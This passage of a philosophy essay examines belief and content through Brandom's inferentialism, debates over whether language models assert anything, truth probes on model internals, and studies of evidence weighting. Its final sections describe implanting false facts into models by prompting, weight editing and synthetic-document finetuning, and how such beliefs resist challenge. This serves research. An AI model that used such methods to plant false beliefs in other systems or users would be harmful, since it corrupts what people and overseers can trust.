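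The contrast applies to content as well as knowledge. Sellars wrote in 1958 that words describe objects, rather than merely label them, only because they "locate these objects in a space of implications". Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, lists the difference between labelling and describing among the lessons that philosophers should have taught cognitive scientists. The engineer's claim that the bridge will hold ten tonnes implies that a nine-tonne lorry can cross, and a cracked support would count against it. The parrot draws no conclusions from its squawk and treats nothing as evidence against it, so the squawk is at most a label for the green light.

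Sellars's demand on observers seems too strict, since people can see that there is milk on the table without ever having thought about their own reliability. Brandom weakens it. A quarry worker might be able to tell sound stone from cracked stone by tapping it, but not be able to say how he does it or realise how good he is at it. On Brandom's view, he can know which stones are sound if his foreman has checked his record, because the foreman can supply the justification. But such cases have to be exceptions, because if nobody in a community ever gave reasons, its members' reliable responses would be no different in kind from the parrot's.

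Philosophers often cite Ludwig Wittgenstein's late notes, published in 1969 as *On Certainty*, for a similar idea. In §105 he writes that all testing of a hypothesis takes place within a system, which he calls "the element in which arguments have their life". When the engineer tests the bridge with a loaded lorry, she takes for granted that the weighbridge works and that steel doesn't mend itself overnight. If she doubted all such things at once, no reading could be evidence for or against the bridge's soundness.

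The remark is about testing, and by itself it implies nothing about when two beliefs are the same. To conclude that people with different systems have different beliefs, we would need something like the positivists' premise that a claim's meaning is the way to test it. Wittgenstein also says, in §98, that people can treat the same proposition at one time as something to test and at another as a rule for testing. For example, the engineer relies on the lorry's weight when she tests the bridge, but that weight is in question when someone checks the weighbridge. If the proposition is the same in both roles, its identity doesn't depend on its exact place in the system. In any case, the engineer and her neighbour share nearly all of their system, including the assumption that cracks are bad for bridges.

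### Commitment, entitlement and incompatibility

In Brandom's account, set out in *Making It Explicit* (1994), a speaker who asserts something gives other people permission to rely on it and repeat it, and takes on a duty to defend it if they challenge her. That duty is her commitment. She is also committed to whatever follows from her claim, even if she hasn't noticed that it follows. Entitlement is the right to a commitment. Someone who says that a bridge will hold, but is only guessing, is committed to the claim but not entitled to it.

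Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. A person can still be committed to both, because people contradict themselves. A man who says that a bridge will hold and also that one of its main supports has cracked through is committed to both claims and entitled to neither.

A speaker can show that she is entitled to a claim by arguing for it from other claims, as the engineer does. She can also refer the challenger to someone else who made the claim, as the neighbour does with his uncle, or appeal to her own reliability as an observer. Brandom holds that people are entitled to many claims by default, until someone challenges them, because if every reason needed a further reason before it counted, nobody would be entitled to anything. A challenge needs backing too, so a child who answers every statement with "why?" doesn't deprive anyone of entitlement.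 A challenger usually asserts something incompatible with the claim, which gives her a commitment of her own to defend.

Brandom mostly avoids the word "belief" because he finds it ambiguous. It can mean only the commitments a person acknowledges, or also all the commitments that follow from them. If the neighbour has never thought about nine-tonne lorries, he believes that such a lorry can cross the bridge, but only in the wider sense. In either sense, the commitment is a social standing. It is less like a sentence stored in the brain than like a debt, which is real but cannot be found by examining the debtor's body.

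### Keeping score at the bridge

In conversation, people keep track of what each of them is committed and entitled to, and Brandom compares this to keeping score in a game. To understand what someone says, according to Brandom, is to know what she has committed herself to, what would entitle her to it and what is incompatible with it. In the following example, the haulier keeps score while the neighbour talks to an inspector. These are the claims they make:

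- H: the bridge will hold ten tonnes
- L: a nine-tonne lorry can cross
- C: one of the main supports has cracked through
- U: the neighbour's uncle has driven ten-tonne loads over the bridge for thirty years
- P: the crack is only in the paint

The haulier thinks that L follows from H, that C is incompatible with H and L, and that P is incompatible with C. She also thinks that U is a good reason for H, but not if C is true.

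1. The neighbour asserts H. The haulier counts him as committed to H and L. Nobody has objected, so he is entitled to both by default.
2. The inspector, who has just looked at the bridge, asserts C. The neighbour is still committed to H and L, but he has lost his default entitlement and has to defend himself.
3. The neighbour replies with U. Nobody disputes it, so he is entitled to U. But thirty years of safe crossings reveal little about a bridge that has since cracked, so he doesn't regain his entitlement to H.
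4. The inspector looks again, withdraws C and asserts P. Now U supports H, and the neighbour is entitled to H and L again.

| After move | Neighbour committed to | Neighbour entitled to | Inspector committed to | Inspector entitled to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H, L | H, L | nothing yet | nothing yet |
| 2 | H, L | neither | C | C |
| 3 | H, L, U | U | C | C |
| 4 | H, L, U | H, L, U | P | P |

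(The table leaves out whatever else follows from the inspector's claims.)

The neighbour was committed to H throughout the conversation, but his entitlement to it changed. He had it by default at the start, lost it, and regained it by argument at the end. If the engineer now joins them, asserts H and produces her figures, the haulier will count her as having the same commitment as the neighbour but a different entitlement. So on Brandom's account, the neighbour and the engineer share the belief about the bridge, and their grounds affect only their entitlement to it. This is hard to combine with basis dependence, because the scorekeeper has no reason to say that the neighbour lost one belief and gained another during the conversation.

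### Content as what counts for and against

The neighbour's reason no longer supported the conclusion once the inspector mentioned the crack. In standard logic this can't happen, since a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add more. But most everyday reasons can fail in this way. In *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* (2024), Ulf Hlobil and Brandom define the content of a claim by the reasons for and against it, without assuming that good reasons always remain good when premises are added. Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024), which explains part of their book, describes the aim as finding the right mathematics for concepts that have no formal definition.

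The notation X ⊢ Y means that the claims in X, taken together, imply Y. Hlobil and Brandom explain this in terms of what people may accept and reject. If X ⊢ Y, then nobody is entitled to accept everything in X while rejecting everything in Y. If nothing stands to the right of the sign, then nobody is entitled to accept everything on the left, so the claims on the left are incompatible. A single sign can therefore express both kinds of reason:

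- U ⊢ H, so U is a reason for H.
- C, H ⊢ , so C is a reason against H.
- U, C ⊬ H, so U is no longer enough once we add C.

Simplified a little, the content of H then consists of two sets:

H as a premise: { ⟨X, Y⟩ : X, H ⊢ Y }

H as a conclusion: { ⟨X, Y⟩ : X ⊢ H, Y }

The premise set shows what H contributes to other claims. It contains ⟨∅, {L}⟩, because H implies L on its own, and ⟨{C}, ∅⟩, because H and C are incompatible. The conclusion set shows what supports H. It contains ⟨{U}, ∅⟩ but not ⟨{U, C}, ∅⟩. Two sentences have the same content if they have the same premise set and the same conclusion set.

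Block also defined inferential role using a pair of sets, but for many theorists those sets contain whatever inferences people are disposed to make. Hlobil and Brandom include only good inferences, so a juror who infers guilt from tea leaves doesn't make tea leaves part of what "guilty" means. They also record which additional claims would stop a reason from being a good one. This is a very pure form of content dependence, because the content is a pattern of justification.

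It still doesn't separate the engineer's belief from her neighbour's. Her calculation and his uncle's experience both belong in the conclusion set for H, whether the believer is the engineer or the neighbour. The content of a claim includes every reason there could be for it, whereas a believer's actual ground is just one of those reasons.

### When the scores differ

The definition takes for granted which implications are good, but people disagree about that. Suppose the neighbour thinks the council's gritting lorry weighs nine tonnes, while the engineer thinks it weighs eleven. He thinks H implies that the lorry can cross, and she doesn't. Each uses their own opinions as extra premises when keeping score, so they get different consequences from the same words. If content consists in consequences, they seem not to share a content after all, which is the problem holists have with disagreement.

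Brandom replies by looking at how people report one another's beliefs. A *de dicto* report describes a belief in terms that the believer would accept, for example that the neighbour believes the old bridge will hold ten tonnes. A *de re* report describes what the belief is about in the reporter's own terms. If the inspector knows that the old bridge has the thinnest steel in the county, he can say that the neighbour believes, of the bridge with the thinnest steel in the county, that it will hold ten tonnes. The neighbour doesn't know that the steel is thin and wouldn't describe his belief this way. But the report lets the inspector's colleagues compare the neighbour's claim with what they know about the bridge.

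On this view, people can communicate even if they draw different consequences from a claim. They need to keep track of what the speaker thinks the claim commits the speaker to and what they themselves think it does, and be able to move between the two. Brandom adds that neither person's opinion determines what actually follows from the claim. The engineer thinks that the neighbour's commitments depend on the gritting lorry's actual weight, whatever he thinks it weighs, and he thinks the same about hers.

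This explains well how two people with different opinions can argue about the same bridge, but it is less clear that it gives them a shared content. In his report, the inspector replaces the neighbour's words for the bridge but keeps the words "will hold ten tonnes", and he has his own view of what follows from those. He could rephrase them too, but eventually he has to use some words of his own and treat the neighbour as committed to what they express.

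Brandom's account of knowledge also depends on shared claims. To say that the engineer knows that the bridge will hold, the haulier has to attribute to her both the commitment and an entitlement to it, and undertake the same commitment herself. This makes sense only if both of them can make the same claim. They can if some implications are good no matter who is keeping score. Brandom thinks that some are, but that people can say which ones only from their own point of view. Someone who doubts that this is enough can instead hold that two people share a claim's reference and truth conditions while differing in how they reason with it.

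### Believers who give no reasons

Apes and babies don't ask for or give reasons, yet they appear to have beliefs. In experiments that Josep Call published in 2004, great apes chose between two cups, one of which contained food. When an experimenter shook the empty cup and it made no sound, some apes chose the other one. *Language and Thought* (2025) treats it as settled that animals and infants can reason about many subjects without words, and leaves open only how strong this ability is.

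Brandom distinguishes sentience, the awareness that people share with many animals, from sapience, the understanding of concepts. He can accept that the ape expects food in the other cup, but he would deny that this expectation has the kind of content that can serve as a reason or need one. Yet the silence of the first cup looks very much like the ape's reason for choosing the second. Brandom could answer that the ape responds to a reason without being able to treat it as one, since it can't offer the silence in defence of its choice or withdraw a claim when another ape objects. This difference is real, but it only shows that apes have a simpler kind of belief than people do.

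Infants raise a further problem because they grow up to take part in the practice. Adults treat a two-year-old's first words as requests and claims, correct them, and gradually hold her to them. For this to work, the child has to notice that something went wrong and expect something different next time, and it is natural to call that a change of belief. Brandom can say that the child has standing in the practice before she has the ability to take part in it, just as a baby can own a house before she can sign a contract. This explains how she gets her first commitments, but not how she can learn from correction.

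The objection has less force for the belief about the bridge. An ape may test a branch before putting its full weight on it, but nothing an ape does would distinguish a branch that holds ten kilograms from one that holds eleven. Exact load limits involve measurement and calculation, which people learn by giving and checking reasons. So it is plausible that only participants in this practice, or those who rely on them, can believe that a bridge will hold ten tonnes, even if simpler beliefs don't require such a practice.

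### A regress of rules

If norms determine what a speaker is committed to, we need to know what it is to follow a norm. Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to add 2 repeatedly. When he gets to 1000, he continues with 1004 and 1008, and he thinks he is going on in the same way. Brandom calls the view that following a rule means consulting a statement of it, such as "add 2", regulism. The standard objection is that this view leads to a regress. The pupil can apply the statement correctly or incorrectly, so he would need another rule for applying it, and another for applying that one.

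The opposite view, which he calls regularism, is that following a rule is just behaving in a regular way. If so, the pupil has made no mistake, because his numbers also fit a pattern, adding 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that. Any series of numbers fits some pattern, so on this view nobody could ever get a series wrong.

*Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”* (Sambrotta, 2026) describes Brandom's position as a way to avoid both extremes. On this view, people follow rules by taking part in a practice whose members treat moves as correct or incorrect, usually without stating any rule. For example, when the pupil writes 1004, the teacher shakes her head and the pupil tries again.

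Critics ask what it is to treat a move as correct. If treating a move as correct is just a regular tendency to reward some moves and punish others, the account is regularism about the teacher instead of the pupil, and a teacher might regularly punish the right answer. If the teacher's response must be correct too, it depends on further norms, and the regress seems to start again. Anandi Hattiangadi argued in 2003 that Brandom doesn't escape this dilemma. Brandom accepts that norms rest on further norms and denies that anyone could explain them in wholly non-normative terms.

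The regress may be harmless, since the teacher can respond correctly without consulting anything. But if Brandom is right that no non-normative description is enough to establish that someone follows norms, then people could not settle whether a language model takes part in the practice from an account of its training, mechanism or behaviour alone. They would have to decide whether it is right to treat the model as a participant.

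### Whether language models take part

*LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* argues that chatbots only simulate assertion, even though they can offer reasons and withdraw claims. The argument, which Sambrotta defends, uses the distinction between following a rule and merely conforming to a pattern. A model's outputs often fit the norms of inference because the text it learned from fits them. When adults correct a child, they treat her as having made a claim that she has to answer for, whereas training a model, according to the article, only adjusts its statistics, even when people's ratings guide the training.

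Sambrotta considers other descriptions of a chatbot's claims. One is that the chatbot speaks on someone's behalf, but usually no identifiable person stands behind a particular answer. Another is that it is like a child who has partly learned to make assertions, but he thinks models respond to a different sort of norm, about which word fragments go together. He is more sympathetic to the idea that users engage in make-believe, treating the outputs as if a responsible speaker had produced them. He calls the outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions although nobody undertakes the commitments that assertions involve.

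His earlier article, *If God Looked Into AIs* (2023), reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. The journal *Nature* and two editors' associations had called for a ban on naming ChatGPT as an author because it can't take responsibility for what it writes. Sambrotta argues that if it can't, it isn't a competent language user either, since understanding a claim involves taking responsibility for it. He says that to hold someone responsible, people must be able to sanction them, and present machines can't experience anything as a punishment or reward. He allows that future systems might be able to.

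The two arguments don't fit together well. In the 2023 article, Sambrotta follows Wittgenstein in holding that rule-following doesn't depend on any inner representations. If so, calculating the probabilities of word fragments shouldn't disqualify a model any more than the firing of neurons disqualifies the engineer. The argument about sanctions avoids this problem because it concerns how people can treat the model. But people usually correct a claim about a bridge by pointing out the mistake, which can work without hurting whoever made the claim.

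The details of training make it easier to judge the comparison with teaching. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, describe the usual way of using people's ratings. For a given prompt *x*, people compare two answers and choose the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the preferred one, *y*ʷ, gets a higher score than the other, *y*ˡ. They do this by minimising the average of

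−ln σ(*r*(*x*, *y*ʷ) − *r*(*x*, *y*ˡ))

where *r* is the score and σ(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). If both answers get the same score, this quantity is about 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, it falls to about 0.13. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores without changing too much from what it produced before.

The formula represents neither what an answer commits anyone to nor why the raters preferred it. One rater might apply a norm of inference, preferring an answer because it withdraws the claim about the nine-tonne lorry after a report of cracks. Another might just like the answer's tone. The formula treats both preferences alike. This supports Sambrotta's view that such training differs from holding someone to a claim. But it doesn't show that a model can learn only which word fragments go together, because enough preferences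 based on that norm would favour models whose answers follow the inference.

Arai and Tsugawa think Brandom's semantics is a good basis for explaining what models' outputs mean. They reject truth-conditional semantics, which identifies a sentence's meaning with the conditions under which it is true. In their view, models produce sentences without regard to such conditions, so on that theory the outputs would have no meaning, which they find counterintuitive. This argument won't persuade Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who argue that the outputs have no meaning. A better reason to use Brandom's semantics is that it explains content by public norms and not by inner intentions, so it can apply to a model's sentences before anyone has decided whether the model has a mind.

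Because of that neutrality, the argument might show that the sentence about the bridge has content when a model produces it, but not that the model believes it. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge significant tensions between Brandom's theory and the way models process text. They also propose that truth for a language model is a kind of consensus, which comes partly from human feedback. This fits poorly with Brandom, who distinguishes what everyone takes to be correct from what is correct. For example, the bridge could collapse even if every rater preferred the answer that it would hold.

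Ryan Simonelli gives a more direct defence of models in *Sapience without Sentience* (2026). He argues that having a concept means mastering the inferential role of a word, and that training on text alone could in principle be enough for this. He therefore thinks it possible that future models, at least, could understand what they write about bridges, or even about colours and pains, without being conscious. On this view, the parrot lacks understanding because it cannot tell what follows from "the bridge will hold" or what counts against it, not because it lacks the right kind of experience. A model might be able to tell both.

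Simonelli and Sambrotta both draw on Brandom, but Simonelli emphasises the practical ability to tell good inferences from bad ones, while Sambrotta emphasises the standing of someone who is answerable for a claim. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) requires both, because it describes scorekeeping as part of a practice in which participants assess one another and hold one another to account. A model can do some of this within a conversation. If the neighbour tells it that a support has cracked through and then asks for the best route across the bridge for his lorry, it might point out the conflict. But a model usually has nothing to lose when a user catches it in a contradiction, and the next user won't hear about it.

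### Having a content and answering for it

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that these disputes often depend on which theory of meaning people adopt. If speaking requires intending an audience to recognise one's intentions, models don't speak. If it requires a causal link to the world, the answer depends on whether a model can inherit that link from the people who wrote its training text. If it requires only the ability to help coordinate what people say and do, models already speak. For example, a user who asks what Paris is known for can explain that he meant the one in Texas, and the model will adjust its answer. Leighton recommends starting with what these theories agree on and adding requirements only for a particular purpose.

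Leighton separates being sensitive to norms from being responsible under them. A system is norm-sensitive if it adjusts its outputs when they violate a norm. An agent is norm-responsible if she recognises her claims as her own, sees that they bind her and accepts the consequences when she is wrong. He thinks current models are norm-sensitive but not norm-responsible. Their outputs are "commitment-apt", meaning they can serve as claims in other people's reasoning, but the models don't own them.

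A map can have content without having beliefs. If it marks a bridge as able to carry ten-tonne traffic, drivers can draw conclusions from it, an inspector's findings can conflict with it, and it is wrong if the bridge can't carry the load. But nobody would ask the map to defend itself. Leighton thinks that a model's outputs get their content in a similar way, from their use in a practice where people check claims and correct them. Unlike a map, however, a model can respond to a correction.

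Leighton argues that models don't own their claims, partly because a model that accepts a correction about the capital of Australia may repeat the mistake in a new conversation. He takes this to show that no genuine revision occurred, but someone with amnesia can also change his mind and then forget. His better evidence is that a model may argue for an action in one conversation and against it in another, and may not treat the difference as something it has to explain, even when given both arguments. He says that to be responsible, a system would have to identify its earlier reasoning as its own, treat it as binding on what it says later, and reconcile the two when they conflict.

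Researchers could look for at least the outward signs of these abilities, and developers might build systems that show them. Yet Leighton also says that the gap is conceptual and that better training won't close it, although he restricts his analysis to current designs. If the requirement is self-consciousness, researchers may never be able to tell from behaviour whether a system meets it. A future system might, however, meet a requirement to keep track of its earlier claims and answer for them, while a person who never does so might not.

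The distinction also clarifies the kind of mistake a reader can make in relying on a model. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's terms to describe model-written text whose claims are stronger than their backing allows. Readers treat those claims as established and reason from them, but nobody holds the source to account for the results. If a model writes that a bridge will certainly hold ten tonnes, a haulier may use that as a premise when she plans her route. Her reasoning is about the bridge, and it goes wrong if the bridge is weaker than the model's answer implied. The sentence must have content for this to happen, but the model doesn't have to be committed to it.

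On Brandom's account, the engineer, her neighbour and the model's answer could all share a content, even if only the engineer and her neighbour have a commitment. If the answer did carry a commitment, we would still have to ask whether it belonged to the model, its developers or someone else. The model's own explanation of its answer can't show that the model has a commitment either, since the explanation, like the answer, might be something someone could commit to but nobody has. Experiments are needed to find out whether the explanation at least identifies what produced the answer.

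## Belief-like states inside language models

A model's explanation of its answer is more text from the same program, so researchers need another way to check it. They can record a network's internal activity while it processes a sentence, change any of the values and run the sentence again, which nobody can do with a human brain. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) think researchers need this access because the usual behavioural evidence is weak. People reveal how confident they are by betting, but a language model can't receive the winnings and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for an internal representation of truth, some way the network marks a claim as true or false and uses that mark to generate text.

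### Reading a state and changing it

The usual tool is a probe. To find out whether a model distinguishes true claims from false ones, researchers go through four steps:

1. They collect claims whose truth is settled and label each one true or false.
2. They feed each claim to the model and save the list of numbers, *h*, that one layer computes for the last word fragment.
3. They train the probe to predict the labels from these lists. A simple probe computes σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where *w* is a list of weights as long as *h*, *b* is a single number, and σ turns the result into a probability that the claim is true.
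4. They test the probe on claims that it has not been trained on.

The probe never receives the text, so if it does well on new claims, *h* must carry information that helps separate true claims from false ones. One can picture *w* as a direction in a space with as many dimensions as *h* has numbers. The further a claim's *h* lies in that direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the claim being true.

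A well-known early example comes from the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs on 64 squares. In 2023, Kenneth Li's team trained a network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", with no description of the rules or the board. It learned to predict mostly legal moves, although the game has far too many positions to memorise. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the team then trained probes to tell from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty, and that the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

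A probe can also find information that plays no part in what a system does. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her wrist, but the child doesn't use that information to move her hand. So researchers follow probing with intervention, changing the internal state and checking whether the behaviour changes to match. Li's team altered Othello-GPT's internal activity to match a board on which one disc had changed colour. The network then tended to predict moves that were legal on the altered board, even though the list of moves it had been given was the same.

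*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) studies games in which some facts are hidden from the players. It defines a model's "internal belief" as a probe's estimate of a hidden fact, and separately measures how much the model uses that information when it acts. On most theories of belief, information that a model never uses would not count as a belief.

### Four conditions on a belief-like state

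Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. The table applies them to claims about bridges.

| Condition | Example of passing | Example of failing |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy:** the probe's readings are mostly right on settled claims that the model should get right | It rates "steel is stronger than balsa wood" true and "balsa wood is stronger than steel" false | It does no better than guessing on such claims |
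| **Coherence:** the readings fit together logically and survive rewording | It rates "the bridge will hold" likely and "the bridge will not hold" unlikely | It rates both likely |
| **Uniformity:** the same method of reading works across subjects | A probe trained on claims about cities also works for bridges | It works only for cities |
| **Use:** the model relies on the state as it would on a belief | When researchers push the state for "the bridge will hold" towards false, the model sends a heavy lorry another way | The model's advice stays the same |

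Accuracy matters because beliefs are supposed to help explain why models do so well, and only mostly true beliefs could do that. But accuracy isn't enough to show that a probe has found beliefs. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true claims from false ones, using claims such as "Penguins can fly", none of which contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly" to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, although some of the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. Researchers have to train probes on settled claims, and among those claims truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. A probe may have learned to detect one of these properties instead of truth.

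Researchers can test whether a probe's readings are coherent without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd. Collin Burns and colleagues trained probes to find readings that were coherent in roughly this way, and those probes also did badly with negations. Herrmann and Levinstein think this happened because too many properties are coherent. What most Westerners believe, for example, may be about as consistent as what a model believes. They also want a probe to work on combinations of statements it handles separately, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

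The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement that better tools might make easier to meet. If a model tracked truth differently for each subject, they would grant that it had beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not read its beliefs about a new subject.

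To test whether a model uses its belief-like states, Marks and Tegmark asked it whether various statements were true while shifting its activity from the "true" region towards the "false" region, or the other way round. If its answers get systematically worse, that is evidence that it was relying on those states. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a shopper who wants to save money and asks a model which of two record players to buy, one costing $50 and the other $75. Researchers push the model's state for "75 is bigger than 50" towards false, and it now recommends the $75 one "because it is cheaper".

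Testing whether a model uses a representation is harder for beliefs than for grammar. If researchers change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" where it had predicted "are". But the effect of a belief depends on other things, such as the model's aims. True beliefs would help both a model that aims to inform and one that aims to mislead, but the two would write very different things.

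In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against these four conditions. They trained linear probes on the running state that each layer passes to the next, and on single attention heads, which move information between words. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and pushing their activity along the probes' directions reliably changed their later behaviour. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy alone, because a property that merely coincided with truth in the test sentences and that the model didn't use would not have had that effect.

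Even a good probe may be detecting truth rather than belief, because researchers label the training claims by whether they are true, not by whether the model believes them. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) raises this objection and defines beliefs by their effect on behaviour, whether or not they are correct. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that methods for reading beliefs off internal states are too fragile in any case. The trouble with negations supports their view, but the test of whether a model uses these states already involves behaviour. A stronger test would use claims that a model consistently gets wrong, because a probe for truth and a probe for belief would then give different results.

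### Whether any condition concerns grounds

Accuracy and coherence concern content, because they relate a state to the world and to other claims. Use concerns attitude, because a state that guides what a model writes does more than represent a claim. Uniformity concerns how the model encodes its states and how easily researchers can find them.

None of the four conditions is about the grounds for a belief. Coherence comes closest, but it only requires that a model's state for "the bridge will hold ten tonnes" agree with its state for "a nine-tonne lorry can cross", not that the model accept one because of the other. A state could meet all four conditions whether it came from inspection reports or from a lucky guess on a forum.

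Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring a model to draw reasonable or well-supported conclusions from its evidence, instead of requiring accuracy. They grant that this may be more appealing philosophically, because developers control the training text and could trick a model into terrible beliefs, much as a demon might trick a person. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test. It is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to accept after training on most of the high-quality internet. They also think that true beliefs explain success better than reasonable ones do. These practical reasons don't show that grounds are irrelevant to belief. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves suggest that reasonableness might be the better condition for models trained on specially prepared text, which could make their beliefs very inaccurate.

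Goldstein and Levinstein draw a different list of conditions from theories of representation. They ask whether a network's states carry information about the world, whether the states cause its outputs, and whether it reasons with them in ways familiar from everyday psychology. They also ask whether relations among the states mirror relations among the things represented, as when a model's states for colours are arranged like the colours themselves, and whether the states arose through a process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five conditions. But they think beliefs also require stable dispositions to act, and they reach no verdict on whether models have these. Models' behaviour in games suggests the kind of planning that goes with beliefs and desires, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't find the data decisive. On their view, a model might represent the bridge as strong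 without believing that it is.

Selection is the only condition on either list that concerns the past. A state meets this condition if training favoured it because it was useful. That history might explain why a model has any state for the strength of bridges, but not the model's grounds for representing the old bridge as strong.

### The same answer with different evidence behind it

One person has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses, and another has seen twenty heads in forty. Both may think heads is as likely as not, but if the next toss is heads, the first should change her estimate more. A standard calculation treats every possible bias of the coin as equally likely at the outset and gives the probability of heads after *k* heads in *n* tosses as (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2). The new toss raises it from 0.5 to 0.6 for the first person, but only to about 0.51 for the second.

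Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used this difference to ask whether language models keep track of how much evidence they have. They distinguish the content of a belief, here the model's current prediction, from its weight, the number of new observations that the prediction is worth. To measure weight, they gave a model evidence in which a proportion π of the tosses were heads, added *m* new tosses in which a proportion κ were heads, and fitted the model's later predictions to this equation:

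*p* = *c* + *a*π + *S*κ

Here *a* measures how much the old evidence still affects the prediction, *S* measures how much the new evidence affects it, and *c* is a constant. The weight is *m* · *a* / *S*. For an ideal reasoner, this weight equals the number of tosses in the old evidence, regardless of how they are presented. If *m* is 16, *a* is 0.5 and *S* is 0.4, the weight is 20, so a model that had seen 64 tosses would be treating them as only 20.

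The researchers tested nine models with between 8 and 397 billion parameters. When they listed the outcomes of 64 tosses one by one, the evidence had a weight of 20 to 53, depending on the model. When they gave only the totals, which an ideal reasoner would treat as the same evidence, the weight was 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. But when models reasoned first and wrote down the counts, the weight was 58 to 67 in both cases. If a model wrote down the wrong count, its answer followed that count.

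In another test, the researchers directly changed the internal activity of models so that the models gave the answer a different record of tosses would have produced. In two of the smaller models, sixteen new tosses undid the change, but a passage of the same length about a town library did not.

Li and colleagues conclude that models hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and work out its weight again from whatever text they are given. Even the answer depended on how the researchers asked for it. In one small model, the prediction of the next coin toss closely followed a list of outcomes and was almost unaffected by a stated rate, while the estimate of the number of heads in a hundred tosses showed the reverse. This fits poorly with the single degree of belief that Smolin and Wilder inferred from models' answers, although they found that it described only highly capable models well.

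The result counts against the idea that a model's grounds are always part of the state behind its answer. But it is about coins and evidence given in the prompt, and the amount of evidence is only one feature of a ground. The sentence about the bridge comes from training, so the model has no text to reread.

### Implanting a fact

Researchers can also choose how a model comes to accept a claim. This is the nearest thing to an experiment on the engineer and her neighbour, because copies of one model can come to affirm the same sentence by different routes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of implanting 24 false facts, mostly in the model Llama 3.3 70B.

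One was to state the fact in the prompt. For each fact, they had another model write twenty system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and kept the most convincing.

Another approach was to edit the model's weights directly, using AlphaEdit. Suppose researchers want a model to accept that cakes bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. The method treats part of the network as a store of paired items. It finds the internal activity that corresponds to the subject, the temperature for baking cakes, and changes the weights so that this activity leads to "450°F". Such methods were designed for single associations, so the researchers split each longer story into many short claims and edited those in.

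The third method, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model further on text written for the purpose. The researchers first wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact is true, including background, supporting arguments and consequences. They then had a model write 40,000 varied documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and trained the target model on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

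The supporting story is needed partly because one false claim raises questions about others. If gravity falls off with the cube of distance instead of the square, either a year has a different length or something else keeps it the same. Earlier tests of editing mostly checked whether a model could repeat the new fact and draw simple logical consequences from it. Slocum and colleagues used tasks in which the fact matters less directly. They asked models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance.

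Models given the fact in their prompt and models trained on documents both usually relied on the fact in such tasks, but did worse with blatant falsehoods. Some effects extended to distantly related questions. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The edited models did badly throughout. An edit often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without producing a coherent view, and adding more rewordings of each claim didn't help.

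### Challenging an implanted fact

When the researchers challenged the models, those given the false fact only in a prompt often gave it up, while most of those trained on documents kept it. In one test, the researchers told a model that its developers had just trained it on something false, and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the implanted fact over four turns, and some of the trained models tried to persuade it instead. Having a trained model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 word fragments, made almost no difference. In one case, the model's reasoning mentioned that people usually recommend 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F.

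Blatant falsehoods were less secure. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as the mistake when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This inconsistency makes it hard to say what the model believed, much as it is hard to say what a person believes when they act on a claim but deny it on reflection.

When the researchers applied an ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge, to the implanted facts, it mostly classified them as true and the real facts as false. This happened both in models trained on documents and in models given the fact in their prompt. The prompted models readily dropped the facts under pressure, so the probe can classify a fact as true even when the model's conviction is very weak.

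A harder test used a smaller model in which the researchers had implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones. They added 20 facts they had not implanted, trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects at a time, and tested them on the one left out. The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's original training text ended and three of the five about earlier events that were false but conceivable. Even when the probes detected a false fact, the model may not have disbelieved it. The probes may have picked up traces of some other difference, such as the synthetic documents containing more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

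Slocum and colleagues count resistance to challenge as a sign of deep belief, whereas attitude dependence requires a belief to respond to evidence. These criteria can be compatible, because someone who knows that cakes bake at 350°F shouldn't give that up whenever a stranger objects. But here the objections were good ones, because the claims being challenged were false. If no argument could shift a view, it would be a deep belief by Slocum and colleagues' measure, but Helton would not count it as a belief at all.

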